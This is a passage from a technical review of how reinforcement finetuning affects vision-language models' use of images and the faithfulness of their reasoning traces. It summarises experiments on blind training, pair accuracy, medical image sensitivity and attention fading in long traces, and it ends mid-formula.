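Puzzles may also need less reasoning than they seem to. Cao and colleagues generated their 6,500 training puzzles with a program, and the model went through them twice, so it could have learned to recognise and complete the patterns without being able to state the rule. Yu and colleagues' matrix task shows that a model can learn such a shortcut on an exercise that people would solve step by step.

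Finally, some of the difference may come from how inconsistency is measured, because the rate includes traces that reach no conclusion, which are more likely on hard problems. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to cut or edit traces on each type of task and measure how often the answers change.

### What an inherent trade-off would mean

A trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness is inherent if no reachable model has both. To state this exactly, let $\Theta$ be the set of models that training could produce from a given starting model, with a given amount of data and computation. Let $A(\theta)$ be a model's accuracy and $F(\theta)$ its score on one faithfulness property, such as consistency. The trade-off is inherent at the levels $a$ and $f$ if

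$$\{\theta \in \Theta : A(\theta) \ge a \ \text{ and } \ F(\theta) \ge f\} = \varnothing .$$

So the claim depends on which levels and property are chosen, and on what counts as reachable. It could be true of a 3-billion-parameter model but false of a larger one.

Drift under an answer-only reward cannot establish it. If a model always uses the right format, its expected reward under the Apple rule is

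$$0.1 + 0.9\,A(\theta),$$

which does not contain $F(\theta)$. A model that is right 65% of the time earns 0.685 on average, whether it contradicts itself in a quarter of its responses or never. If both models are reachable, the reward gives training no reason to prefer the faithful one. The starting model, the sampled rollouts and the relative ease of learning each behaviour determine where a run ends up. A run that ends with an unfaithful model therefore shows only that this model was reachable.

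A single model with high accuracy and high faithfulness would disprove an inherent trade-off at those levels. Failed attempts to train such a model are weaker evidence that the trade-off exists, because another method might succeed. Kancheti and colleagues' constrained run may be a counterexample, at least for consistency, because it raised accuracy while inconsistency stayed near or below its starting level.

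There is also a general argument that consistency alone should reduce accuracy by almost nothing. Any accurate but inconsistent model could write its answer as the last sentence of its trace, then copy that sentence into the answer tags. Its accuracy would stay the same, and a judge that checks only the last conclusion would pass every response. The model would only need to learn to copy, which takes hardly any extra ability.

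Such a trace could still misdescribe the picture or support a different answer until its last line, though a stricter judge would catch that reversal. Yu and colleagues guard against a similar trick with a second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning. They delete the answer from the trace and have another model predict it, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the two predictions match. If accuracy does conflict with faithfulness, the conflict is more likely to involve the requirement that the trace contain true and sufficient reasons.

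### Where a real conflict could arise

Limited capacity is the most obvious source of conflict. A small model may be able to learn to answer well or to describe pictures accurately, but not both, because both skills use the same parameters. A limit on response length could have a similar effect if an honest account of the reasoning doesn't fit. Both conflicts would shrink with a larger model or a longer limit, so they would be specific to a particular set-up.

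A model may also perceive things that it cannot put into words. Whether a cone is closer than a trailer can depend on small differences spread over hundreds of visual tokens. The model might use these differences to get the right answer without being able to explain it truthfully. If the reward or the prompt requires several steps of reasoning, the model has to invent some. It could avoid this by writing only that the cone looks closer, which would be true and consistent with its answer. Accuracy and faithfulness conflict here only if faithfulness also requires reasons that would convince someone who cannot see the picture.

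Flaws in the questions can lower the measured accuracy of a model that answers faithfully from its reasoning. If the listed answer is wrong, a model that describes the picture correctly and answers accordingly loses the reward. If the right answers follow a pattern, such as one number being correct unusually often in counting questions, a guess based on the pattern can be right more often than a careful but error-prone count. Better data would remove both problems.

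Even without such a conflict, training may never produce a faithful model, because GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model samples. If 1% of responses are both correct and faithful, a group of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance.

Yu and colleagues tested whether their model was limited in this way. They chose eight tasks on which its traces had almost no influence and, before reinforcement finetuning, trained it to imitate traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without these examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement finetuning, and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4, and the runs with more examples finished at roughly 50% to 63% accuracy. On these tasks, the traces had little influence because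 of where training had started, and the same model could become both more accurate and more dependent on its reasoning.

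## How models gain accuracy without learning from images

A model can earn the reward for a correct answer without using the image, just as it can without following its reasoning trace. If this happens often, reinforcement finetuning strengthens the model's tendency to answer without the image. Accuracy on visual questions can then rise even though the model has learned little or nothing from the training images.

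Researchers test for this with blind training, which is reinforcement finetuning with the images removed or replaced by blank ones. They then test the model with real images. Most of the experiments below score only the answers, so they show whether an answer depends on the image but not whether the trace describes the image correctly or agrees with the answer. The main exception is a study of medical images, which also searches the traces for visual claims.

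### Earning the reward without the picture

Suppose a geometry problem comes with a diagram and the text "The acute angles of a right triangle are 2x and 3x degrees. Find x." The model can solve 5x = 90 and answer 18 without the diagram. If the text is only "Find x", the model can guess a value that is often correct in problems of this kind. Rewarding such answers can also strengthen general skills, such as setting up an equation, that later help on problems with pictures.

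Even before reinforcement finetuning, early visual question-answering models relied more on the text than on the image, a finding that *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) credits to Goyal and colleagues.

Many questions in current tests and training sets still allow this. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, asked untrained models the same questions with and without the picture and calculated how much of their accuracy remained after correcting for guessing:

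$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are accuracy with and without the picture, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a mathematics test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 46.5% with pictures and 39.4% without them, and random guessing would score 26.0%. The model therefore kept about 66% of its above-chance accuracy without pictures. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it kept only 27%.

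Models can also answer some questions in ViRL39K, a dataset used for reinforcement finetuning, without seeing the pictures. On a sample of its questions that had no answer options, Google's Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy when the pictures were missing, and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

### Training on blank and mismatched pictures

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 training problems. In separate runs, they replaced every picture with a blank one, swapped the pictures for random ones from the dataset, or kept the pictures but deleted the conditions and question from the text. The table shows the trained models' average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with the pictures and text intact.

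| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank pictures | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random pictures | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text deleted | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training on blank pictures produced about half of the normal gain in the smaller model and 86% of it in the larger one. The 7B model did best after training on random pictures, but its lead was only 0.7 points and the table has no error ranges, so the difference could be chance. The pattern also appeared with other training data. When trained on CLEVR, a classic visual reasoning dataset, the 7B model averaged 52.4% after blind training and 51.9% after normal training.

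Blind training works because the model sometimes gets the right answer without seeing the image. Given blank images, the untrained 7B model answered 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems correctly. At that rate, about 40% of groups of five rollouts could contain at least one correct answer for GRPO to reinforce, or fewer if the correct answers cluster on a few problems.

The model's accuracy with blank pictures rose only to 14.1%, and blind-trained models had no clear advantage over normally trained ones when the test pictures were also blank, so better guessing about what was missing does not fully explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training strengthened general reasoning, and results by question type support this. On MathVerse problems with most of the information in the text, the 7B model rose from 54.8% to 59.8% after normal training and to 58.8% after blind training.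 On problems with most of the information in the picture, it rose from 45.8% to only 47.5% and 47.2%, respectively.

These models still needed pictures at test time. Replacing the test pictures with blank ones lowered average accuracy by 22.8 points for the normally trained 7B model, 21.6 points for the blind-trained one, and 21.7 points for the untrained one. A model can therefore use pictures to answer questions even if its improvement during training did not come from them.

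In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that their GRPO-trained model lost almost no accuracy without pictures, and that a model trained with DAPO, a related algorithm, gained 3.5 points on MathVista. But Zhang and colleagues' normally trained 7B model fell from 70.0% to 33.4% on the same benchmark when given blank pictures. The two groups used different training data, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the claim that trained models can do without pictures altogether is doubtful.

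Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" in their paper's title to mean traces in which a model invents the missing information. However, they measure only answers, and they discuss traces in a single example. In that example, the trained model wrote a confused trace and answered wrongly with the picture, but reasoned directly from the question and answered correctly without it.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeePhys Pro* that blind training also improves accuracy on physics problems with real pictures. They deleted text from the training problems and varied how many images they masked. The results suggested that the model was learning from the remaining text and statistical patterns in the dataset.

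Their benchmark also shows that larger, newer models depend heavily on text. Each of its 1,000 problems has four versions, with more of the information moved from the text into the picture at each step. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% with text alone to 35.8% with everything in one picture. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% to 53.0%. The largest average drop in a single step, 7.4 points, came when the labels and quantities moved into the diagram. High-school students did about equally well on the text-only and picture-only versions. These tests cover finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement finetuning caused the weakness.

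### How much of the gain needs real images

Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Geometry3K. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on 1,288 filtered problems, with the vision encoder frozen. They used three random seeds for each of four training conditions: real pictures, blank pictures, no pictures, and captions instead of pictures. All accuracies below come from 601 test problems with real pictures.

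| Training input | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | – | – |
| Real picture | 41.3% | 23.8 | 100% |
| Caption | 34.6% | 17.1 | 72% |
| No picture | 31.2% | 13.7 | 57% |
| Blank picture | 29.9% | 12.5 | 52% |

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version once with real pictures and once with blank ones. Training with real pictures added 149 correct answers, and training with blank ones added 116, or 78% as many. The 95% interval for this share is 64% to 92%, which does not include variation between training runs.

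Some of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that the scoring program can read. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) raises this possibility for its own finetuned model, which gained 17 to 27 points on questions like those in its training data. To check, Ye and colleagues looked only at the 497 problems for which the 3B model gave a readable answer before finetuning. On these problems, training on blank pictures still produced 51% of the gain from training on real images, so learning the answer format doesn't explain the result.

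The 48% of the 3B model's gain that blind training did not recover may reflect learning from the images. It is not a direct measure of that learning, because a model that can see the diagram also gets more correct answers, and therefore more useful feedback.

### Pair accuracy

To find out which visual skills had improved, Ye and colleagues built pairs of pictures that share a question but differ in one fact, so that the two correct answers differ. For example, a point labelled P might have an x-coordinate of 3 in one plot and −2 in the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures:

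$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

$C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly for the first picture of pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{j,b}$ is the same for the second. A model that ignores the pictures receives the same input twice, so if it always picks its most likely response, it gives the same answer twice. That answer can be right for at most one picture, so the product $C_{j,a}C_{j,b}$ is 0 for every pair and the model's pair accuracy is zero.

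This guarantee holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that guessed at random among 14 coordinates would get about one pair in 196 right. Pair accuracy is also stricter than counting how often the answer changes with the image, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

In one set of pairs, an arrow marks a point and the model only has to read its value. In another, which Ye and colleagues call the grounding task, the question names a point and the model has to find it before reading its coordinate. Their use of "grounding" concerns the answer, not whether the statements in the trace are true.

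The 100-step geometry training mostly made the 3B model better at reading marked values, and it did not need real training pictures to do so. Pair accuracy on that task rose by 14.3 points with real pictures and 13.8 with blank ones. On the grounding task, pair accuracy rose by 1.8 points with real pictures, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and fell by 2.8 with blank ones.

At 7B, training with real images improved the grounding score slightly, by 3.5 points from a base of 76.8%. The interval for this gain, 1.3 to 5.8 points, excludes zero, and the gain was similar on newly generated pairs. Blind training added only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Training with images can therefore teach a larger model something about finding objects, even when the model could get most of its gain on the main benchmark without them.

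### Losing grounding in long runs

Ye and colleagues also trained the 3B model twice with real pictures, for 400 steps each time, and left the vision encoder trainable in both runs. The table gives accuracy on Geometry3K and pair accuracy on the grounding task.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Grounding, run 1 | Grounding, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
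| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

Most of the benchmark gain came in the first 100 steps and lasted to the end. Grounding rose slightly, then fell below its starting level. The final losses of 4.8 and 4.2 points are too large to be explained by chance variation between test questions. The benchmark score also did not reflect some changes in what the model could do. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 benchmark answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the number of correct answers rose by only three.

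The cause of the loss is unclear because Ye and colleagues' training differed from the 100-step runs in its length, treatment of the encoder, selection of problems and reward. The result shows that a model can lose visual skills even when its training data includes real pictures, but it does not show that long training always damages those skills.

Each of the three blind-trained 3B models failed 45 to 51 grounding pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same for all three. All three models were wrong on 40 individual pictures from these pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. In 14 of those cases, they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. Models trained on real pictures often made the same mistakes. The blind-trained models had no training pictures to learn these mistakes from, so training probably strengthened tendencies that the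 untrained model already had.

Once a model has learned to answer without using the video, the change may be hard to undo. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026), a training penalty for ignoring the video worked much better before the model had learned to do this than afterwards.

### Medical images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested whether medical models change their answers when the image changes. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two published versions finetuned with reinforcement learning, one on text-only medical questions and one on questions with images. They took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each one with its own image, with a blank image and with a random image from the same benchmark.

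A model's image sensitivity is the share of questions on which a random picture changes its answer. The table compares the original model with the version trained on images.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained | Image sensitivity, original | Image sensitivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 62% | 60% | 42% | 32% |
| PMC-VQA | 50% | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| SLAKE | 60% | 55% | 45% | 43% |
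| VQA-RAD | 54% | 63% | 43% | 29% |
| Average | 56.5% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 39.8% |

The gain in accuracy amounts to nine more correct answers out of 400, and accuracy fell on two of the four benchmarks. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of each difference in the averages is about 3.5 points. The 2.3-point rise in accuracy could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 8.4-point fall in the model's sensitivity to images probably isn't.

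Zafar and colleagues conclude that the trained model ignored the image in the 60.2% of cases where it gave the same answer for both images. This conclusion is too strong, because the correct answer may also be the same for both, for example if both show a normal liver. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by using paired tests in which the correct answer changes.

Part of the fall in sensitivity has little to do with using the image well. Zafar and colleagues report how often the random picture turned a right answer wrong and how often it turned a wrong answer right, so the remaining changes must be from one wrong answer to another. These fell from 7.4% to 3.3% of questions, about half of the total fall. Cases where the model was right only with the correct picture fell less, from 26.8% to 23.2%.

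Training on text alone did not reduce the model's image sensitivity, which was 50.0%, or improve its accuracy, which was 56.2%. On PathVQA, the model scored 65% with random images and 56% with the correct ones. The correct images may have made its answers worse, but with only 100 questions, the difference could be chance.

Zafar and colleagues used a program to search each trace for visual claims that did not repeat the question, such as a statement that a region is "irregular" or "visible". Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of all responses that contained such a claim but kept the same answer with a random picture. It was 38% for the original model and 43% for the one trained on images. Among only the responses that made a visual claim, the share with an unchanged answer was 54.5% for the original model and 60.9% for the trained one.

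A response can count as hallucinated under this measure even if everything in its trace is true, because the program looks for certain kinds of words and does not compare them with the picture. The rise in the rate also adds little to the result on image sensitivity. Visual claims appeared in 68% of the original model's responses and 70% of the trained model's. If claims and unchanged answers were unrelated, the rate would have risen from about 35% to about 42%, a larger increase than the one observed.

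Cohere Labs Community's plain-language account of the study, *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, describes the 61% as cases where the trained model's description did not influence its answer. The experiment cannot establish this, because nobody changed only the descriptions. It shows only that visual language in a trace is weak evidence that the answer depends on the image.

One example does show a conflict within a trace. When the researchers replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal, the text-trained model wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal anyway. The image-trained model also identified the wrong kind of scan, but declined to call the liver normal.

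### Questions that only the picture can answer

If models learn to bypass pictures because many training questions allow it, a natural remedy is to train on questions that require the picture. Ye and colleagues look for such questions, but the untrained model must also answer them correctly some of the time, because otherwise GRPO would have no correct answers to reinforce.

The questions are about generated plots of labelled points. One plot has eight points, and the model must give the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second version of the plot, only K8 moves, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. A model without the picture might answer −1 both times and get only one right. To get both right, it has to compare the heights of the points, find K8 and read its x-coordinate.

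Ye and colleagues call this task discovery. It would be easier if the question named K8 or an arrow pointed to K8, because the model would not have to work out which point to read.

The K8 plots come in three types of pair, in equal numbers. In one type, the change makes a different point the lowest. In another, the picture changes but the answer stays the same, so the model also has to ignore irrelevant changes. For 720 such pairs, the training data include the coordinate question and a simpler one that asks only for the point's label. With two plots and two questions per pair, this makes 2,880 prompts.

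Before training, Ye and colleagues tested the 7B model without the images to check whether the task required them, and only 133 of 46,080 responses were correct. They then trained the model with standard GRPO, giving half a point for the format and half for a correct answer. The reward had no term for using the image. Each plot was a separate prompt, so the model could earn a reward for one plot in a pair without getting the other right.

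The training plots had 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. This score counts each answer separately. Of 50 pairs like K8's, the number with both answers right rose from 14 to 40. The model kept improving on the denser test plots long after it had started earning nearly the full reward in training.

These tests limited the model's output to 32 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. They measure whether the answer depends on the image, not whether a reasoning trace would describe the image correctly. This kind of task also doesn't require the answer to depend on the trace.

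### What the blank-image and caption controls show

Ye and colleagues replaced the test pictures with blank ones to confirm that the trained model used the plots. Discovery accuracy fell to zero. It reached exactly zero partly because the model's default answer, 0, is never a correct coordinate in these tests.

They also trained on the same questions with blank pictures to test whether the improvement came from the training pictures. Over four seeds, discovery accuracy with real test pictures fell by an average of 3.3 points after 30 steps, whereas it rose by 32.1 points after training on real plots. In geometry, by contrast, training with blank pictures had recovered 52% to 78% of the gain.

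However, the blind-trained model almost never earned the reward for a correct answer, so it had much less to learn from. To address this difference, a third version of the training kept the real plots and added to each prompt a caption that a larger model had written without knowing the question. On similar plots, the untrained model could answer 58.0% of the 8-point questions and 44.5% of the 12-point questions from the caption alone.

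When trained with captions, the model still earned nearly the full reward by the end of training, but it learned less about finding points in the plots. Its discovery accuracy on plots without captions rose by 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for the same three seeds trained without captions. Even with captions at test time, it scored at most 65.5%, below every model trained on the plots alone.

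This comparison is the strongest evidence that questions with a shortcut weaken visual learning, because both groups of models had the same pictures, questions and scoring rule, and plenty of correct answers to learn from. The captions did not answer every question, so the model probably had to use the plots for some of them, which would explain the 12-point gain.

### How far coordinate plots generalise

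After training, pair accuracy on the separate grounding task, where the question names the point, rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But on a task with marked values in another visual format, the gain was at most 5.3 percentage points. These results suggest that the model learned to find points in coordinate plots, not to read every type of chart.

Training only on synthetic plots also made the model worse at ordinary questions, so Ye and colleagues mixed the plots with problems from ViRL39K. The table shows accuracy after 30 steps, with one training run per mixture and the same number of prompts in each.

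| Training data | Discovery, 20 points | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary problems only | 46.0% | 54.8% | not reported | not reported |
| One-third plots | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Plots only | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

When plots made up one-third of its training problems, the model gained most of the new skill and stayed close to its original accuracy on the other tests. But it improved less on ViRL39K than the model trained only on ordinary problems. Training on plots seems to add a skill without improving general visual reasoning much. When the model trained only on plots, most of its loss in accuracy was on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because none of the plot questions are multiple-choice.

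Training on questions that require the image is also not enough to teach every visual skill. When Ye and colleagues trained models on another synthetic dataset with three question templates, the models improved by 15 to 23 points at reading marked values but did not improve on the grounding task. The skills a model learns seem to depend on which visual operations the questions require.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works with photographs or medical scans. A program can move one point in a plot and calculate the new answer exactly, but it is harder to change one fact in a photograph without leaving other clues, and the rest of the scene may reveal the answer. Ye and colleagues name natural images as the next test.

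Some evidence suggests that reinforcement can improve how models use images in less artificial tasks. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to act over several turns in four environments, and the models became better at answering visual questions about those environments. After training, researchers could recover about as much information from the vision encoder as before, but more from the language layers. This fits the results on coordinate plots, where the encoder was frozen and only the language model was trained.

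## How the image loses influence during long or tool-assisted reasoning

Tests with blank or swapped images show whether an answer depends on the image, but not when during a response the image stops influencing the model. In 2025, two groups proposed that the image's influence fades as the reasoning trace gets longer, because the model relies more and more on its own text. Some newer models crop and enlarge parts of the image while they reason, which should restore its influence. In tests so far, however, replacing the crops has barely changed accuracy.

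### Why a longer trace could weaken the image

When a VLM predicts its next token, each layer of the network gives every earlier token, whether from the picture, the question or the trace, an attention weight. This weight sets how much of that token's content goes into the prediction. The weights add up to 1. If $w_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, the image's share of attention is

$$s_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{image}} w_{t,i} .$$

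The number of visual tokens stays the same while the trace grows. Suppose the image takes up 400 tokens, the question takes up 50, and all tokens get equal weight. The image's share is then 400/450, or 89%, at the start of the trace and 400/1,050, or 38%, after 600 tokens. Real weights are far from equal, but the example shows that the share can fall just because the text gets longer, even if the model has not learned to ignore images.

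A growing trace can also carry mistakes forward. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that counted three people in a picture of four. Once "three" is in the trace, later steps can take the number from there instead of counting again. Correct observations can get lost too. In an example from *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a model correctly wrote that an angle in a diagram was 55°, then later used 125° for the same angle.

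### More hallucination in reasoning models

Liu and colleagues compared eight published reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. All eight did worse than the originals on five benchmarks that test for hallucination (claims about things not in the picture). On four perception benchmarks, models trained by reinforcement alone scored below the originals, and models that also had a warm start scored lowest. The group published these results as charts without numerical values.

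They also built a test called RH-Bench, with 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Warm start? | Perception accuracy | Tokens per perception response | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | yes | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | yes | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL | no | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
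| MM-Eureka | no | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | no | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1 | no | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |

The two models with a warm start wrote the longest responses and had the lowest perception accuracy. The table cannot show whether the length, the warm start or the training data caused this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain any models under controlled conditions.

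The last column, RH-AUC, is their own metric. They vary the length of a model's reasoning, plot its perception score against its reasoning score at each length, and take the area under the curve. Because they first rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, the metric depends more on the shape of the curve than on how good the model is. For example, ThinkLite-VL beats OpenVLThinker on both kinds of question but has a lower RH-AUC.

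To study length within one model, the group changed the model's internal state while it was writing. They averaged the hidden vectors at each layer over long traces and over short ones, and took the difference, $d^{\ell}$. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's hidden vectors lengthens or shortens its traces:

$$S^{\ell}_{\text{steered}} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}, \qquad -0.15 \le \alpha \le 0.15 .$$

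Accuracy typically rose and then fell as reasoning traces got longer, on both perception and reasoning questions. Longer traces helped with mathematics problems in MathVista, while models scored best on MMHalu, a hallucination test, with short or moderate traces. Empty traces led to lower accuracy than ordinary ones, even on perception questions, so some reasoning helped these models.

Steering a model towards longer traces reduced its attention to the picture and increased its attention to the instructions. In one example, the model correctly found a grey wall when it wrote a trace of normal length, but failed when it wrote a longer one. However, long traces tend to come from hard questions, so the difference vector may also push the model towards whatever state it enters on hard questions.

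### When more reasoning stops helping

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of reasoning in R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 by stopping each trace at a comma, full stop or line break and telling the model to answer immediately. This method resembles the early-answering test of causal dependence, but they used it to find the point at which further reasoning stops improving the answer.

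Accuracy rose substantially over the first part of the trace, then levelled off and sometimes fell. The decline was clearest on MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on seeing the picture correctly. Accuracy there ended more than two points below its peak, almost cancelling the benefit of reasoning. The decline was smaller on MathVerse and LogicVista, where the pictures are simpler and the problems need more inference.

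The researchers then had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main error. About 55% came from misreading the picture and 33% from faulty logic. Many of the perception errors were recoverable, meaning the model gave the right answer when its reasoning was cut off at some earlier point. The paper says that 32.35% of perception errors were recoverable, but elsewhere calls the recoverable share a majority. Both could be right if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would make it 59% of perception errors.

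Either figure overstates how often the model first read the image correctly and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer, because the model gets several chances to be right and needs only one success. If it guessed at random among four options at each of four cuts, it would be right at least once 68% of the time. Stopping early also makes some correct answers wrong. The net loss from reasoning too long is closer to the two-point fall in accuracy, and Tian and colleagues call the recoverable share a loose measure.

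### Separating length from finetuning

Reinforcement finetuning could weaken the image's influence by teaching the model to write longer traces, or by changing how it uses the picture at any length. Different comparisons bear on these two possibilities:

| Comparison | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against finetuned model | finetuning, data and usually length | neither |
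| One model steered towards longer or shorter traces | length, plus any side effects of steering | length, approximately |
| One model's trace cut off at several points | how much of the trace the model has written | length |
| Original and finetuned models with traces of similar length | finetuning | finetuning |

Most of the evidence in the two 2025 papers concerns length. It shows that a fully trained reasoning model can do worse when it reasons for too long, but not that reinforcement caused this weakness. The model before reinforcement might show the same decline if it wrote equally long traces. Reinforcement also does not always lengthen traces. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which traces became shorter as accuracy improved.

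*Faithful-MR1* contains a comparison similar to the one in the last row. On 788 mathematics problems that put the information in the picture, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote 401 tokens per response, and a version trained with VPPO wrote 382. VPPO is a reinforcement method that gives more weight to tokens that depend on the picture. Training raised accuracy from 26.5% to 41.9%, but both versions correctly stated about 65% of the visual facts needed for the solution. VPPO is designed to keep the model using the picture, so plain GRPO might give a different result.

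### What attention can and cannot show

Attention to the image can fall without reducing the image's influence on the answer. A small attention weight on one visual token can determine the answer if that token shows the number the question asks about, while a large weight on an empty background may make no difference.

The model can also use visual information indirectly. If the question follows the picture in the prompt, the network can copy information from the picture into the question's internal vectors, and later tokens can get it by attending to the question. The shift towards instruction tokens that Liu and colleagues describe may therefore be partly a change in where the model gets visual information, not only greater reliance on what is typical in text.

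The measurements are also limited. Tian and colleagues plot the decline in Vision-R1's attention to the image for one randomly chosen problem, averaged over all layers. The average could hide a few layers that still attend strongly to the image.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's access to the image and checking whether its answers improve. Tian and colleagues tried this in two ways. In visual replay, they showed the model a smaller copy of the image at four points in its reasoning trace. With a focus prompt, they inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back" at similar points. Both caused an immediate jump in attention to the image.

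In the paper's results on four benchmarks, visual replay raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points for VLAA-Thinker and 1.3 for Vision-R1. The focus prompt raised it by about 0.6 points for each model. These modest gains support the idea that poor access to the picture limits accuracy late in a trace. However, replay also interrupts the model with a new user message, which might help by itself. Showing an unrelated picture at the same points would test this. The results do not justify the paper's claim that visual forgetting is "the fundamental cause" of the limit on reasoning.

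### Testing perception inside the trace

Tian and colleagues also changed the training reward so that the model would keep track of the image. Their method, VAPO, first has GPT-5 write ten true and ten false short claims about each training image. GPT-5 does not see the question, so its claims are about the image in general.

During training, the method picks 20 random points in each rollout. At each point, it gives the model the trace so far and one claim, and asks whether the claim is true. If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the perception reward is

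$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\Big(1.5\,\frac{a_k}{T}\Big),$$

where $a_k$ is the position of the check and $T$ is the length of the trace. A check at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the beginning. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}} = 1]\, R_{\text{perc}} .$$

Only rollouts with a correct answer can earn the perception reward. Otherwise, the model could score well on the checks by writing almost no reasoning.

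The perception reward can have a large effect despite its weight of 0.1, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If all the rollouts answer correctly in the right format, only their perception rewards differ, and the division turns even small differences into full-sized advantages.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with VAPO averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. The two models had different training data, so a fairer comparison is VAPO with and without its perception reward. In an ablation, adding the reward raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 49.0% to 52.5%. Doubling the reward's weight to 0.2 lowered the average to 51.9%.

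During training, the model's scores on the claims fell sharply at first, then rose along with accuracy. Tian and colleagues suggest that the rewards for accuracy and format dominated early. The finished model's attention to the image declined more gradually in their example, and its average accuracy kept rising to the end of the trace.

The reward tests whether the model can judge a claim about the picture when asked, but it does not check the statements in the reasoning trace. A model could correctly judge that a bus is on a trailer and still write something false about the bus in its trace.

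### Training attention directly

*Faithful-MR1* describes a two-stage method that trains attention directly. Gemini 3 Flash, given the correct answer, first draws boxes around the parts of each training picture needed to verify that answer.

The first stage is supervised training on 6,000 examples. The researchers add a special "focus" token before the reasoning begins and train the model to direct 80% of that token's attention to the boxed regions. If $s$ is the share of attention that falls inside the boxes, the extra loss is

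$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focus}} = -0.8 \log s - 0.2 \log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s$ is 0.8. They apply it in the last four attention layers and add it to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.1.

The second stage is reinforcement on 13,200 examples. For each rollout, the program calculates the probabilities of the next token at every position twice, once with the original picture and once with the boxed regions masked. The difference between the two is

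$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t),$$

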